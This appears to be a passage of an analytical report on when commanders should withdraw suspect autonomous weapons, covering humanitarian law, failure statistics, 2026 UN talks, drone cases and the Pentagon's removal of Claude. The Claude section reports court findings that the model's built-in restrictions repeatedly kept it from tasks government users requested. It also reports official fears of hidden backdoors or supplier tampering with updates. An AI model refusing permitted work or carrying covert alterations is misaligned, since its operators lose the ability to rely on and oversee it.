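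States also disagree about how much doubt counts. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. On that reading, the 8% chance of an attack after an alert in the invented detector example would probably not trigger the presumption, though it would still be a reason to check the ground radar before attacking.

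If any suspicion were enough to ground a weapon, an enemy could also ground drones by using a cheap jammer to make them behave erratically, without having to shoot them down. So "credible" in the premise has to mean something like "rarely produced by a sound system". A mismatch between map and radar may qualify, but an alert from a detector that is wrong eleven times out of twelve probably doesn't.

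What is feasible also depends on what other weapons the commander has. If the only alternative is an unguided rocket that scatters over several hundred metres, the suspect drone may still be the more careful choice, and Article 57(2)(a) would favour it. But feasibility limits only how much an attacker must do to verify targets and minimise civilian harm. The bans on aiming at civilians, on indiscriminate attacks and on excessive harm apply even when no better weapon is available. If both the drone and the rocket would cause excessive civilian harm, the commander can't lawfully use either.

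The argument therefore supports a sequence of duties better than automatic suspension. A commander who credibly suspects a malfunction must make the checks that time allows. If these don't settle the matter, she must confine the weapon to places or tasks in which the suspected fault could do little harm to civilians. If she can't, she must stop using it, because she can't foresee the effects of its attacks well enough to judge them.

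### When a weapon fails to fire

A suspected fault that only keeps a weapon from firing raises few of the legal problems raised by one that makes it hit the wrong target, because a missile that doesn't launch can't hit a school. A commander may keep using such a weapon on purely military grounds, accepting that it will sometimes fail to fire.

There are exceptions. Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible, and an interceptor that fails to launch leaves them exposed. A state that knows its air-defence missiles often fail to launch may have to warn people, open shelters or bring in a second battery. A warhead that reaches its target without exploding is also dangerous, because a child may find it a month later. A 2003 protocol on such remnants mainly requires states to record, mark and clear them after the fighting.

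A failure of the stop control is more serious than either. The targeting software may be working and guiding the drone to the right vehicle when a bus pulls up beside the vehicle. If the operator sends an abort command and nothing happens, she can't perform the duty in Article 57(2)(b). The Protocol doesn't require every weapon to have an abort function, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. But if a commander approved an attack only because the operator could call it off, a suspected fault in that control removes part of the reason for the approval.

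One fault can also cause different kinds of failure, depending on how designers programmed the system to respond. For example, a hypothetical drone that loses its video link will be lost if it is programmed to drop into a field, but it may set a tractor on fire if it is programmed to attack the most tank-like object in view.

### One drone type in three places

Suppose a unit has a type of drone that finds a target inside an area its operator draws on a map. In 2 of the last 40 attacks, the drone abandoned the target and dived at something else up to 600 metres away, and nobody knows why. The observed rate is 5%, but with only 40 attacks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. The unit wants to use it at sea, against a trench and in a town.

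**Open sea.** The target is an enemy patrol boat, and radar shows no other vessel within 20 kilometres. A drone that strays 600 metres will fall into the water, so the expected civilian harm is zero even at a 17% fault rate, and the unit may keep using the system. Most of the Protocol's rules on attacks apply to fighting at sea only if it may affect civilians on land. Customary law and Article 57(4), which requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air, cover much of what those rules leave out.

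This conclusion depends on the sea being empty. Wooden fishing boats may not show on radar, and survivors of an earlier attack may be in the water. The crew should therefore check with a camera before launching and limit how long the drone can search, because an hour-old radar picture is poor evidence that the sea is still empty. In a busy shipping lane, the same attack would raise most of the problems of an attack in a town.

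Suppose enemy soldiers hold a trench in open fields, with a mostly empty village 3 kilometres behind it. A straying drone would probably hit another part of the trench, where the soldiers are also lawful targets. It might also hit the attacker's own troops, which is a strong practical reason for caution, but these rules do not cover that risk. The legal concern is harm to people the law protects even at the front, including medics, the wounded, soldiers trying to surrender and any villagers who stayed.

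Here the commander can limit the drone's use by keeping its search area at least 600 metres from the aid post and the village, using it only where a second drone has checked the ground, and having an operator confirm each target. Operator confirmation will help only if the fault is in how the drone selects targets. If the fault is in the guidance for the final dive, the drone may hit an ambulance even after the operator confirms the right bunker. Changing the mode is an effective precaution only if the new mode does not use the faulty part.

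**A town.** The target is an enemy command vehicle parked near a market. Suppose that a sound drone would be expected to kill one civilian and that a straying one would kill ten. With a 5% fault rate, the expected toll is:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

At 17%, the expected number of civilian deaths would be about 2.5. If the only other weapon is a bomb expected to kill four civilians, the suspect drone is still the less harmful choice. Whether 1.45 or 2.5 deaths would be excessive depends on how much military advantage the commander expects from destroying the vehicle, and the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify.

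Article 57 forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and averaging the possible outcomes is only one way to read that phrase. A commander could instead consider only the most likely outcome. She would then expect one death and could ignore the fault until it became more likely than not, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to minimise civilian harm. She could also plan for the worst case, but that would rule out many attacks with weapons that are working normally.

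The unit will usually have options besides the drone and the bomb, such as using another type of drone, going back to the previous software or waiting for the vehicle to leave the market. If any of these is feasible, using the suspect drone is very hard to justify, and the unit should normally stop using it in towns until somebody has found the cause. The answer is less clear if the vehicle is directing shellfire that is killing people at that moment and nothing else can reach it. Even then, a suspicion that the drone steers toward buses or crowds would weigh more heavily against using it than a suspicion that it misses at random, because the drone would be homing in on the people the law protects.

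### What national policies say about failure

Governments have written instructions more specific than the Protocol's. These instructions bind a state's own forces as policy, and its government can change them without asking other states.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or ask the operator before continuing. The interface must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions off. The directive also applies the department's AI principles, which require that people be able to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior".

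The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the update to be completed by early September. Tan Jingjing (2026), relaying the Washington Post for China's Xinhua news agency in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported that the government had published no new version by late September. Until it does, nobody outside the government can tell whether the rules on deactivation and ending attacks will stay in place.

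Britain's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, or JSP 936, covers AI in general, from office software to weapons. The Ministry of Defence issued it in November 2024 and may have amended it since. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to perform as expected within set limits, which the ministry must keep reviewing as systems learn or move into new settings. A drone tested over green fields, for example, would need another review before a unit used it over snow. The American directive covers some weapons that JSP 936 doesn't, because a gun that follows simple programmed rules can be autonomous without containing any AI.

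More than 50 states have supported the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. It isn't binding, and the American government has changed since. The final version, from November 2023, calls for states to build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It also calls for legal reviews and training that reduces automation bias.

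The American principles and the declaration both require an ability to switch off a system that demonstrates unintended behaviour, but a crew often has to decide while it only suspects such behaviour. Neither specifies how much suspicion justifies switching the system off or whether the operator may do so alone. An armed force that wants its crews to act consistently has to answer those questions in its rules of engagement, as the Patriot commanders did with weapons control status.

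### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

The December 2025 draft by the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, came closer than any existing treaty to a rule for suspect systems. It would forbid the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This is nearly the first premise of the argument for suspension, although it mostly restates existing law. Besides the limits the group's chair urged on states in April 2026, such as timely deactivation, the draft would have states take steps against automation bias and investigate incidents that may have broken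 the law. The group had agreed on these points only provisionally.

The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the final 15 hours of the talks and deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Tan Jingjing adds that they removed references to ethical considerations and a requirement for people to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

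Those accounts come from a single Washington Post story with anonymous sources, but Austria's public statement supports part of it. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December draft does not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable", so negotiators must have added them in 2026 before deleting them.

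The deletion of "predictable and reliable" matters for suspect systems because a weapon with an unexplained fault is hard to describe as either. But the deletion does not make unpredictable attacks lawful, because the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty to take precautions still apply. According to the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, the final text also bases its risk-reduction measures on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

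The chair also recorded that the text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A missile battery with an automatic mode would presumably still meet the definition when its crew switches to a mode that needs human approval. If so, switching modes because of a suspected fault would reduce the danger, but any future rules would still apply.

The next step was a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Before it opened, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed talks on a binding protocol, with a draft due by 2028 and 15 days of negotiation in each of the two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. He cites the votes of 163 countries for a resolution on October 29 as evidence of broad support for controls on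 AI weapons.

The conference overran into Saturday, November 21, and ended with a weaker mandate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result non-committal, but the changes in wording support his account of how the majority gave way.

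According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", given that consensus ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. Supporters of a treaty were disappointed. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted a large majority in favour, though JURIST describes the same 98 states more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

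Almost all governments accept that people should have some control over these weapons, but they disagree on what control means and who decides. Austria wants a treaty requiring that humans always remain in control. Russia also calls human control important, but at the preparatory meeting it said that states should choose the forms of control themselves and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and its directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Turkey told the expert group that references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

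Since 2022 Britain has held that weapons which select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. At the preparatory meeting it praised the experts' report and argued for keeping the work within the CCW. China supported talks towards a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2022 it had proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, defined partly by the impossibility of switching them off once they had started.

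The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favors stricter limits than most of the large military powers. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and require effective supervision with time to intervene. In August, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and called again for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued at the UN Security Council on November 24 that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

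Under the Red Cross's proposal, a fault that nobody can explain could be enough to ban the use of a suspect drone, at least until somebody finds the cause. Under Russia's approach, each government would decide whether a crew has enough control if it can still launch and recall the drone but can't explain what the drone does in between. The Red Cross's rule would protect civilians better, but it could ground useful weapons over harmless oddities unless the Red Cross defined how much understanding is enough.

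A binding rule from the CCW is unlikely before the end of 2028, and one state could block it then. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

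## Taking a system out of use

A commander who stops trusting a system has to decide how much of it to withdraw, for how long, and what her troops will use instead. She may lack the authority to order all of this herself. The law can require her to halt a particular attack, but it leaves these wider questions to the armed forces, which have made similar decisions about ammunition and aircraft for decades.

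### Ammunition lots and grounded aircraft

Factories make shells in lots, batches made from the same materials on the same machines, and mark each shell with its lot number. If a shell explodes too early, the gun crew stops firing that lot, sets the rest aside and reports the number. In the US Army, local ammunition specialists can suspend the lot immediately. The command that manages the stockpile can extend the suspension worldwide while technicians examine and test-fire samples. It then releases, restricts or scraps the lot. American supply codes include a category for suspended ammunition that troops may still fire in a combat emergency. The same reasoning supports the higher threshold for switching off an air-defence battery when missiles are on their way.

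Armed forces ground aircraft in a similar way. A US Air Force mechanic who finds a serious defect marks a red X on the aircraft's forms, and nobody may fly it until an authorised inspector clears the mark. Only a much more senior officer can ground a whole type. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey, a transport aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. A week later, when early evidence pointed to a failed part, the American services grounded about 400 Ospreys. Three months later, they let the aircraft fly again with restrictions. During the grounding, the Navy used older C-2 aircraft to carry people and supplies to its carriers.

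Under the same approach, a drone unit would have five possible scopes for a withdrawal. Armed forces differ in who may order each one, so the middle column lists only who typically can.

| Scope | Who can usually order it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | Its pilot or a maintainer | The cause is probably a broken part or tampering with that aircraft |
| One mode, such as automatic target selection | The commander | The fault affects a function the unit can do without |
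| One software version | The office that manages the drone type | The trouble began with an update |
| Every drone of the type | A service chief or safety authority | The cause is unknown but probably shared, or the failure was severe |
| Everything from one supplier | A minister | The doubt is about the supplier |

An order that covers more drones also grounds more working ones if the suspicion is wrong, which is a good reason to reserve such orders for people who can see reports from many units. But reaching senior officials takes time, and the first pilot to notice a shared flaw cannot ground another unit's drones. One remedy is to let a junior officer suspend a whole type of drone for a day, with the order lapsing unless someone more senior renews it.

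How long a withdrawal should last depends on what would settle the doubt. A unit that suspects jamming in one valley can keep its drones out of that valley until the jammer moves. If it suspects a software flaw, it has to wait for a corrected version or proof that the software was not at fault. A suspension with no review date and nobody in charge of the investigation can easily become permanent by default.

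The choice also depends on the replacement. In a hypothetical case, a suspect drone fails on 20% of sorties and the older model that would replace it fails on 35%. If both fall into empty fields when they fail, the unit should keep the suspect drone. But if the suspect drone sometimes turns back towards friendly troops when it fails, the older model may be better even though it fails more often.

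### Where software breaks the analogy

Testers can judge a large production lot of ammunition from a sample because shells fail more or less independently. If they fire 50 shells chosen at random and none fails, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the others are bad. Failures among 50 drones running the same program are much less independent. If testers fly all 50 over the same field in the same weather, they learn something about each aircraft's motors and wiring, but they have tested the program in only one set of conditions.

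A version number also identifies faulty systems less precisely than a lot number does. A drone's behaviour depends on its main program and on its maps, route files, settings and lists of known targets, so two drones with the same version may behave differently. An order suspending version 4.2 could therefore leave faulty drones in use if the fault is in a map that drones with version 4.1 also carry.

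Crews can go back to an earlier version of software, which they can't do with shells. This is often the simplest form of withdrawal, but the earlier version may be easier to jam. Frequent updates also make old evidence less useful. The German firm Helsing said it was adapting its HX-2 attack drone to constantly changing Russian electronic warfare, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). A crew's bad experience with the HX-2 in one month may therefore be a poor guide to the version it receives a few months later. Evidence can also go out of date when the drone hasn't changed, because a new Russian jammer can make it fail more often.

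A program can be harder to find than a suspended lot of ammunition, which a quartermaster can identify by the numbers on the crates, because the program may be part of other products. When the Pentagon removed the AI model Claude in 2026, it had to replace it in many systems that other companies had built. Unlike a shell, software can also be changed by its supplier after delivery, so an armed force may have reason to withdraw a program that has never failed.

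### How many failures are enough

Suppose an armed force accepts that a certain drone will fail on 5% of sorties, and a unit then has three failures in 20. Its average should be one, so three may look like proof that something has changed. The chance of exactly *k* failures in 20 independent sorties is:

C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* sorties fail. This gives 35.85% for no failures, 37.74% for one and 18.87% for two. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves about 7.5% for three or more, so a perfectly ordinary drone will have a run this bad about once in every 13 sets of 20 sorties. Five or more failures would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

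A commander might therefore prefer to wait for the fifth failure, but waiting keeps a faulty drone in use for longer. The table compares an ordinary drone with one whose failure rate has risen to a hypothetical 20%.

| Failures in 20 sorties that trigger withdrawal | Chance of withdrawing an ordinary drone (5% failure rate) | Chance of withdrawing a faulty one (20% failure rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 79% |
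| 4 or more | 1.6% | 59% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 37% |

A commander who withdraws a drone only after five failures will almost never withdraw one that isn't faulty, but nearly two-thirds of the faulty drones will still be flying after 20 sorties.

The 7.5% is also easy to misread. It is the chance of three or more failures if the drone is sound, and the commander needs to know the chance that the drone is sound after three or more failures. That depends on how common faults are. If 10% of drones have the 20% failure rate and the rest are ordinary, the calculation is:

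(0.10 × 0.794) ÷ (0.10 × 0.794 + 0.90 × 0.0755) ≈ 0.54

The chance of a fault is therefore about 54%. In the earlier harm calculation, the threshold for stopping was 10% in quiet conditions and 50% with missiles on their way, so three failures would be enough to stop in either case, though only just with missiles on their way. After five or more failures, the chance of a fault would be about 94%.

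These figures assume that a commander looks at one set of 20 sorties and that each sortie is independent. If she reviews 100 sorties in five sets of 20, an ordinary drone has about a 32% chance of producing three or more failures in at least one set. Across 100 units that fly 20 sorties each, seven or eight units would normally see three or more failures, and there is about a 23% chance that at least one unit would see five or more. Headquarters therefore shouldn't ground a fleet based only on the unit with the most failures. It should pool the reports from all units, which can reveal a small rise in the failure rate that no single unit could detect.

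Failures in war are often not independent of one another. If all three happened on one night near an enemy jammer, the crew has learned something about that jammer but little about how the drone performs elsewhere. The commander also has to define failure before the count begins. Otherwise, a pilot who starts counting late arrivals and blurred pictures as failures after a bad week will soon have enough to justify withdrawing the drone.

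Severe failures justify acting on fewer cases, partly because they do more harm. In the earlier harm calculation, raising the harm of using a faulty system from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold for stopping from 10% to 1%.

Severe failures should also be much rarer, so each one is stronger evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the armed force accepts a lost drone on 5% of sorties but a turn towards its own troops on only 1 sortie in 10,000. The chance of at least one such turn in 20 sorties is about 0.2%, so a single case is about as surprising as five lost drones in the same number of sorties. The services that grounded 400 Ospreys after one crash reasoned in much the same way, although they also had earlier accidents to consider.

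### Three cases of reported failure

Armed forces seldom publish the counts needed for such a calculation. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* reports that Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using the drones in 2024 because they kept losing contact and missing their targets. The reported cause of these failures was Russian electronic warfare. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence site, drew on The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), about setbacks at the drones' American maker, Anduril. Anduril replied that its drones had hit a significant number of Russian targets.

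Both accounts could be true. If crews flew 1,000 sorties and hit 300 targets, for example, Anduril could point to the 300 hits and the SSU to the 700 misses. Neither has published the number of sorties, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The SSU's decision still counts as evidence that the drone performed poorly, because a service fighting for its country's survival has little reason to stop using a weapon that works. But the decision reflects one organisation's experience on one battlefield. The drone may do better where jamming is lighter or after changes to its radio link. Britain ordered two versions of the Altius for Ukraine in 2025.

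The dispute over the HX-2 drone began with purchasing. On January 19, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders after frontline tests. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources and a German defence ministry presentation from the previous November. The sources described problems at take-off, jamming that cut the link to the operator, and a lack of AI components that the drone needed to control itself. Germany, which pays for the drones, reportedly planned no new order until Ukraine showed interest.

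Helsing denied that Ukraine had suspended orders. Chomsky, in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, relays the company's account that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the drone, that the unit which tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved it for frontline use. The company also reported hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. However, Ukraine could have paused government orders while units were still asking for drones. Trials outside a war zone also can't show how the drone performs against Russian jamming, the main complaint about it.

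In July 2026, DW described a crew flying the HX-2 near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, on a mission that seems to date from March. The motor failed to start on the first attempt, and the drone then had trouble connecting to its ground station, which a sergeant said happens occasionally with this type. After take-off, clouds moved in, the pilot struggled to navigate and the crew abandoned the mission. On its next attempt, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The soldiers mentioned other faults they did not want to make public, but they were in direct contact with Helsing through a support chat. The sergeant said he would keep using the drone because he thought Russia had nothing comparable.

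An outsider can infer almost nothing from one failure in two sorties, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for anyone to judge their performance fundamentally. That is probably right, though it is hard to reconcile with the company's complaint about misleading reports. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate. With so little evidence, it would be sensible to keep flying a limited number while holding back large orders. The crew also had some reason to be patient, because it had seen Helsing's previous drone, the HF-1, improve after a poor start.

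In the third case, the reported withdrawal never happened. The US Army sent three SWORDS robots, small tracked vehicles armed with machine guns, to Iraq in 2007. An operator drove each one and fired its gun by remote control, so SWORDS was not an autonomous weapon system. In April 2008 *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq after a gun moved without a command. Many outlets repeated the story, and some added that a robot had aimed at American soldiers.

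The magazine then corrected its report. The robots were still in Iraq, and the unintended movements had happened in safety tests before deployment. Their manufacturer, Foster-Miller, traced the problems to causes such as a loose wire and said it had fixed them. Soldiers in Iraq reportedly kept the robots in fixed positions, which restricted their use but did not take them out of service. The original story probably spread because it was plausible. An Army official had remarked that one really bad accident could set armed robots back by 10 or 20 years.

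### The order against DJI drones

The US Army withdrew its DJI drones in August 2017 without announcing that any had failed. DJI, a Chinese company, makes the world's most widely used small drones, and Army units had bought many for filming and reconnaissance. The order required units to stop all use, delete DJI's apps, take out the batteries and storage cards, and lock the equipment away. It cited studies by the Army Research Laboratory and the Navy that found cyber vulnerabilities.

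The Army did not publish those studies, but critics of DJI feared mainly that its drones or apps might send video, flight records or soldiers' locations to China. Ordinary performance figures cannot rule this out, because a drone can fly perfectly while it leaks data. DJI said the order surprised it and the Army had not consulted it. Later that month, DJI announced a mode that would block the flight app's internet traffic.

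The Army's ban covered all of DJI's drones, parts and software. This was defensible if the Army doubted the company itself, since a hostile supplier could hide something in any of its products. It was harder to justify if the studies had found only particular weaknesses that software changes could fix. The Pentagon extended the ban in 2018 to nearly all commercial drones, and Congress later restricted Chinese ones by law. In 2021 the press obtained a Pentagon assessment that had found no malicious code in two DJI models made for government users. The Pentagon said the release was unauthorised and still considered DJI's products a potential threat. Clean tests of two models can't rule out a harmful update later, so a withdrawal based on distrust of a supplier is hard to end by testing.

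The Army could be this cautious because it was not using the drones to hold a front line. Ukrainian troops have few substitutes at the same price, and they have flown large numbers of DJI's drones throughout the war despite similar worries.

### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, also concerned what a supplier might do. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. The military used it for research and intelligence analysis, including inside the Maven Smart System. A model that suddenly refused a task or gave altered answers could disrupt a military operation, even though Claude was not a weapon.

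*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

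Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He described the model as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He had also concluded from the negotiations that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, because its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in one operation. The government later became less concerned about remote interference and more concerned that Anthropic might secretly alter an updated version before delivering it.

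Anthropic said that it could not see, change or shut down Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The limits on military use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation in question, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

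These answers largely address the fear of a remote switch, a claim the government backed away from in court. They address refusals less fully. Anthropic trains its models to avoid certain behaviour, so Claude could decline a task without anyone at the company intervening. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Testing can reveal many such refusals in advance, but it can't cover every request.

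Anthropic also cannot prove that it will never tamper with a future version, though the government had no evidence of past tampering. As with DJI, the disagreement is partly over who should bear the burden of proof.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is directed at adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" national security systems. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and many suppliers could put something harmful in an update if they wanted to. Only Anthropic's public criticism set it apart from them, and Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for that criticism.

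Lin also faulted the Pentagon because nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a less intrusive measure, though the law requires a finding that none would work. They could have tried holding Claude at a version they had already tested, for example, or keeping it out of urgent operations. Hegseth had also forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, which the government admitted no law allowed. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier through normal procurement.

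Supporters of the government thought Lin's ruling did not address the practical problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander planning an operation has to know that her tools will work, whatever the supplier's motives.

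On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a different statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which also mentions sabotage and malicious functions but extends to anyone who would "otherwise manipulate" a system. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. The judges therefore asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

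On that reading, the government did not have to show that Anthropic was a saboteur. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the president and the secretary should weigh such risks. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

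Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same law as a defence against people who act by deception, and did not think it covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk under the majority's reading. The majority's reading gives commanders more certainty that their tools will do what they ask, while Henderson's protects suppliers who disclose their products' limits, which armed forces also need to know.

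The rulings take conflicting views of Anthropic's conduct, but they do not strictly conflict in law because each applies to a different statute. The August ruling was still in effect after the September one, so Anthropic had defeated one designation while the other still kept it out of military contracts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

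By then the Pentagon had already given its departments 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's argument that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by relying for months on a supplier it called a danger. But a gradual withdrawal doesn't prove that the fear was insincere. Cutting off a tool that analysts use every day can do more harm at first than a small risk of interference, particularly during the war with Iran.

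*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report from October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it. The Pentagon has instead expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The replacements are black boxes too, and their makers could also alter an update. Changing supplier reduces the danger only if Anthropic was more likely than the others to interfere, or its models were more likely to refuse a task.

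## Testing, re-approval and rebuilding confidence

A unit that has withdrawn a drone over a suspected fault usually wants it back, but time in storage doesn't show that the fault has gone. Maintainers have to reproduce the fault, fix it and check that the repair hasn't caused a new one. Somebody must then decide whether the repaired drone needs another legal review, where it may fly first and what its crews should know.

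### From fault to repair

Suppose the drone that swung north was navigating by camera over snow. Maintainers can play its recorded video back through the same software on a bench. If the calculated position jumps at the same place, they have reproduced the fault and can change one thing at a time until the jump disappears. They can then test the repair by running the new software on the same recording, where the jump should no longer occur.

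Some repairs hide a fault without removing it. If engineers limit how sharply the drone can turn, the pilot will no longer see it swerve, but its position estimate will still be wrong and it will drift off course more gently. A repair that does remove the fault can also create a new one. If the new software ignores the camera over snow, the drone will depend more on satellite signals there, which makes it easier to spoof. Testers therefore need to repeat the tests the drone passed before, as well as the one it failed. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires repeat testing after changes to make sure safety features still work.

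### When the fault will not recur

A fault that nobody can reproduce is the hardest case, because maintainers can't trigger it again to check a repair. They also can't tell whether the cause is confined to one drone. Test flights that find nothing are weaker evidence than they seem, because a drone that swerves on 1 flight in 200 has about a 61% chance of completing 100 test flights without swerving.

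Some faults appear only under conditions that are missing from a test range. Hawley attributes the false missile track behind the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003 to radar interference, which a technician testing one radar alone might never see. Maintainers should therefore recreate as much of the original setting as they can, including neighbouring equipment, and fit a separate recorder to capture the fault if it returns.

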